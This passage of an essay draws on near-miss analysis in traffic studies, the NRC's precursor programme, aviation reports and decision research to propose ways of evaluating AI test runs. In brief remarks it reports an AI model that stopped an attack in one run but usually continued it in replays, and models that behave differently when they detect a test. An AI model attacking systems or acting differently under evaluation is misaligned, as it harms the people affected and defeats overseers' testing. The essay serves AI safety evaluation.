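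Guo and colleagues argue that the difference does not matter because a driver's reaction is not a risk factor. But a risk factor can affect the reaction. If drowsiness both gets drivers into danger and stops them from reacting, it will cause more crashes than we would predict from near-crashes.

Their own results fit this explanation. For every factor they assessed, the estimated risk was smaller when they combined crashes with near-crashes than when they used crashes alone. Suppose distraction makes crashes four times as likely and near-crashes twice as likely. With 11 near-crashes for every crash, the combined data would show an increase of only

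(1 × 4 + 11 × 2)/12 ≈ 2.2 times.

The combined data gave more precise estimates because they contained far more events. The researchers therefore recommend using near-crashes to find risk factors in small studies, and treat the estimated risk as a lower limit.

Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. In a statistical model, each additional near-crash multiplied a driver's expected number of crashes during the study by 1.23, from 0.10 for a driver with no near-crashes to 0.81 for a driver with ten. The crashes and near-crashes come from the same period, so this does not show that near-crashes predict later crashes. Some of the link may also reflect how much each person drove.

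Similar doubts apply to the near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.99) between crashes and near-crashes across weather conditions. Most driving takes place in good weather, so most crashes and near-crashes probably do too. Across levels of traffic congestion, the R² was only 0.50.

A later analysis of the same cars, *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, was less favourable. It used two extreme value methods to check whether researchers' choice of near-crashes had introduced bias. Both showed a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead, the type of conflict in which drivers' reactions differed most.

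### Fixing an event and calculating what could have followed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has calculated the risk of near misses since 1979, when it set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A review committee had recommended such analyses the year before, and the NRC acted shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

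The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Analysts take a real event, such as a power cut at a plant, as a fixed starting point. In a computer model of the plant, they mark the equipment that failed as failed and give all other equipment its normal chance of failing, even if it worked during the event. The model then adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of events that would damage the reactor core.

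The result is the conditional core damage probability. It is the event's branch risk, except that analysts calculate it from a model instead of restarting the plant many times. If a safety system was broken but was not needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, an important precursor if it is at least one in 10,000, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The minimum can be higher for events that shut a reactor down, so that routine shutdowns are excluded. The most recent significant precursor was in 2002, when inspectors found corrosion in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Its probability was six in 1,000, including the effect of other faults at the plant.

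The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) applies the method to a storm at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. On 10 August 2020, winds of over 100 miles per hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two emergency diesel generators supplied power for about 25 hours. Debris blocked a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, but operators bypassed the strainer and both generators kept running.

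The analysts calculated a conditional core damage probability of eight in 10,000 for this event, even though it would count as a success in a pass/fail assessment and inspectors found no violation of more than minor significance. The most likely route to core damage accounted for about 35% of that probability. It would have required both generators and two emergency cooling systems to fail, and operators to be unable to restore power within 30 minutes.

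The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions. The plant had portable pumps and generators for such emergencies, and without them the probability would have been about ten times as high. The analysts had little experience to show how reliable this equipment is, so they assumed that it fails three times as often as permanently installed equipment. Branching resampling avoids such assumptions, but only where evaluators can restore the system and its surroundings.

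### Seventy-four precursors and no accident

The number of nuclear near misses is a poor measure of the total risk. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. The two most serious, both power losses, account for about 65% of the combined risk.

The low thresholds also make the number of precursors sensitive to the rules for counting them. In 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana had a conditional core damage probability of six in a million. It did not count as a precursor because the threshold for such events at that plant was 18 in a million. A loss of power at a Texas plant did count, though its probability was lower, at four in a million.

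The record cannot show whether the probabilities are accurate. Duane Arnold was one of the two most serious events, and the other had a probability between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Since the two make up 65% of the risk, all 74 precursors together imply about 0.001 to 0.003 core-damage accidents in the decade. No US plant had one, but there would still have been at least a 75% chance of none even if every estimate had been 100 times too low.

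### Aviation incident reports

Aviation has large collections of incident reports, but the number of reports is difficult to use for predicting accidents. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which help investigators identify hazards. But reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report.

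Event counts from nuclear facilities are ambiguous in the same way. The Department of Energy (2026) reports 947 events at its sites in the 2022 fiscal year, 1,104 in 2023, 1,059 in 2024 and 917 in 2025. It advises readers to consider changes in workload and reporting practices before drawing conclusions from these trends. The 17% fall from 2023 to 2025 could therefore reflect safer work, less work or less reporting.

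Flight-tracking data avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone choosing to report. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found more than 15,000 occasions on which a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

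The warning signs were in the records before the collision, but the investigators looked at this airport because a collision had happened there. To find out whether close approaches predict collisions, they would need the same counts for airports that have not had a collision.

### Why there is no fixed ratio

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded that they could prevent serious accidents by reducing minor ones. Critics have objected that Heinrich's insurance records are not available to check, and that a single ratio cannot apply to every kind of accident.

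The 100-Car data support the second objection. In Guo and colleagues' figures, there were about 25 near-crashes for every crash in conflicts with the car ahead, six in conflicts with the car behind, and two in events that involved only one vehicle. About 4% of the conflicts with the car ahead ended in a crash, compared with a third of the single-vehicle events. One driver could therefore have many more near-crashes than another but a lower risk of crashing, and the same could be true of AI systems.

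Minor accidents can also have different causes from disasters. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had been reassured by a low rate of personal injuries. That rate mostly reflected everyday accidents such as falls, which have little to do with whether a refinery will explode. Similarly, training an agent to make fewer small policy errors may not reduce the risk that it attacks someone's computer.

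### How people interpret a near miss

A near miss can make people feel safer, even when it is evidence of danger. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a clear success, and much lower after a failure.

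In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, but only one group read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. The risk felt lower to them, though they did not necessarily think that failure had become less probable.

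The description of a near miss affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened.

Evaluators who read AI transcripts could make the same mistake with, for example, the internal research model, which stopped its attack in the original run but rarely did so in Anthropic's replays. Publishing the branch risk would help, but perhaps not enough, because the participants who took more risks also had the failure data. Evaluators should therefore describe such a run as one that would usually have ended in harm, rather than one in which the model corrected itself.

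### Which conditions hold for AI runs

Near misses were most informative when they could have led to an accident in the same way that actual accidents happen. A short gap behind a driver who runs a red light meets this condition, unlike a short gap in a slow queue. Branch risk meets it better than any traffic measure, because the harmful continuations start from the exact state that the run reached. Process near misses are more like the short gap in a queue, since a skipped check may have had no chance of causing harm.

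The measure also has to be objective. Two people who time the same gap on film should get nearly the same answer, but they may disagree about whether a manoeuvre looked dangerous. For AI runs, a program can check whether a salary file left the company, but it is harder to decide whether a message was deceptive or threatening.

Aviation and nuclear reports also show the value of a complete record. AI evaluators can log every test run, so their counts, unlike counts of incidents that companies choose to publish, need not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

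Sampled AI runs are weakest in how closely the test resembles real use. Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed the same intersections where the crashes had happened, yet a few hours of rain may have spoiled one of their estimates. AI evaluators usually use simulated tools and invented tasks, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

Researchers need enough accidents to check their predictions. The 12 intersections had 58 crashes in four years, enough to expose large errors in the predictions. AI developers could run a similar check on common failures, such as false claims about tool use. For the rarest and most serious harms, they have the same problem as the NRC, which can calculate how close an event came to disaster but has too few disasters to test the calculation.
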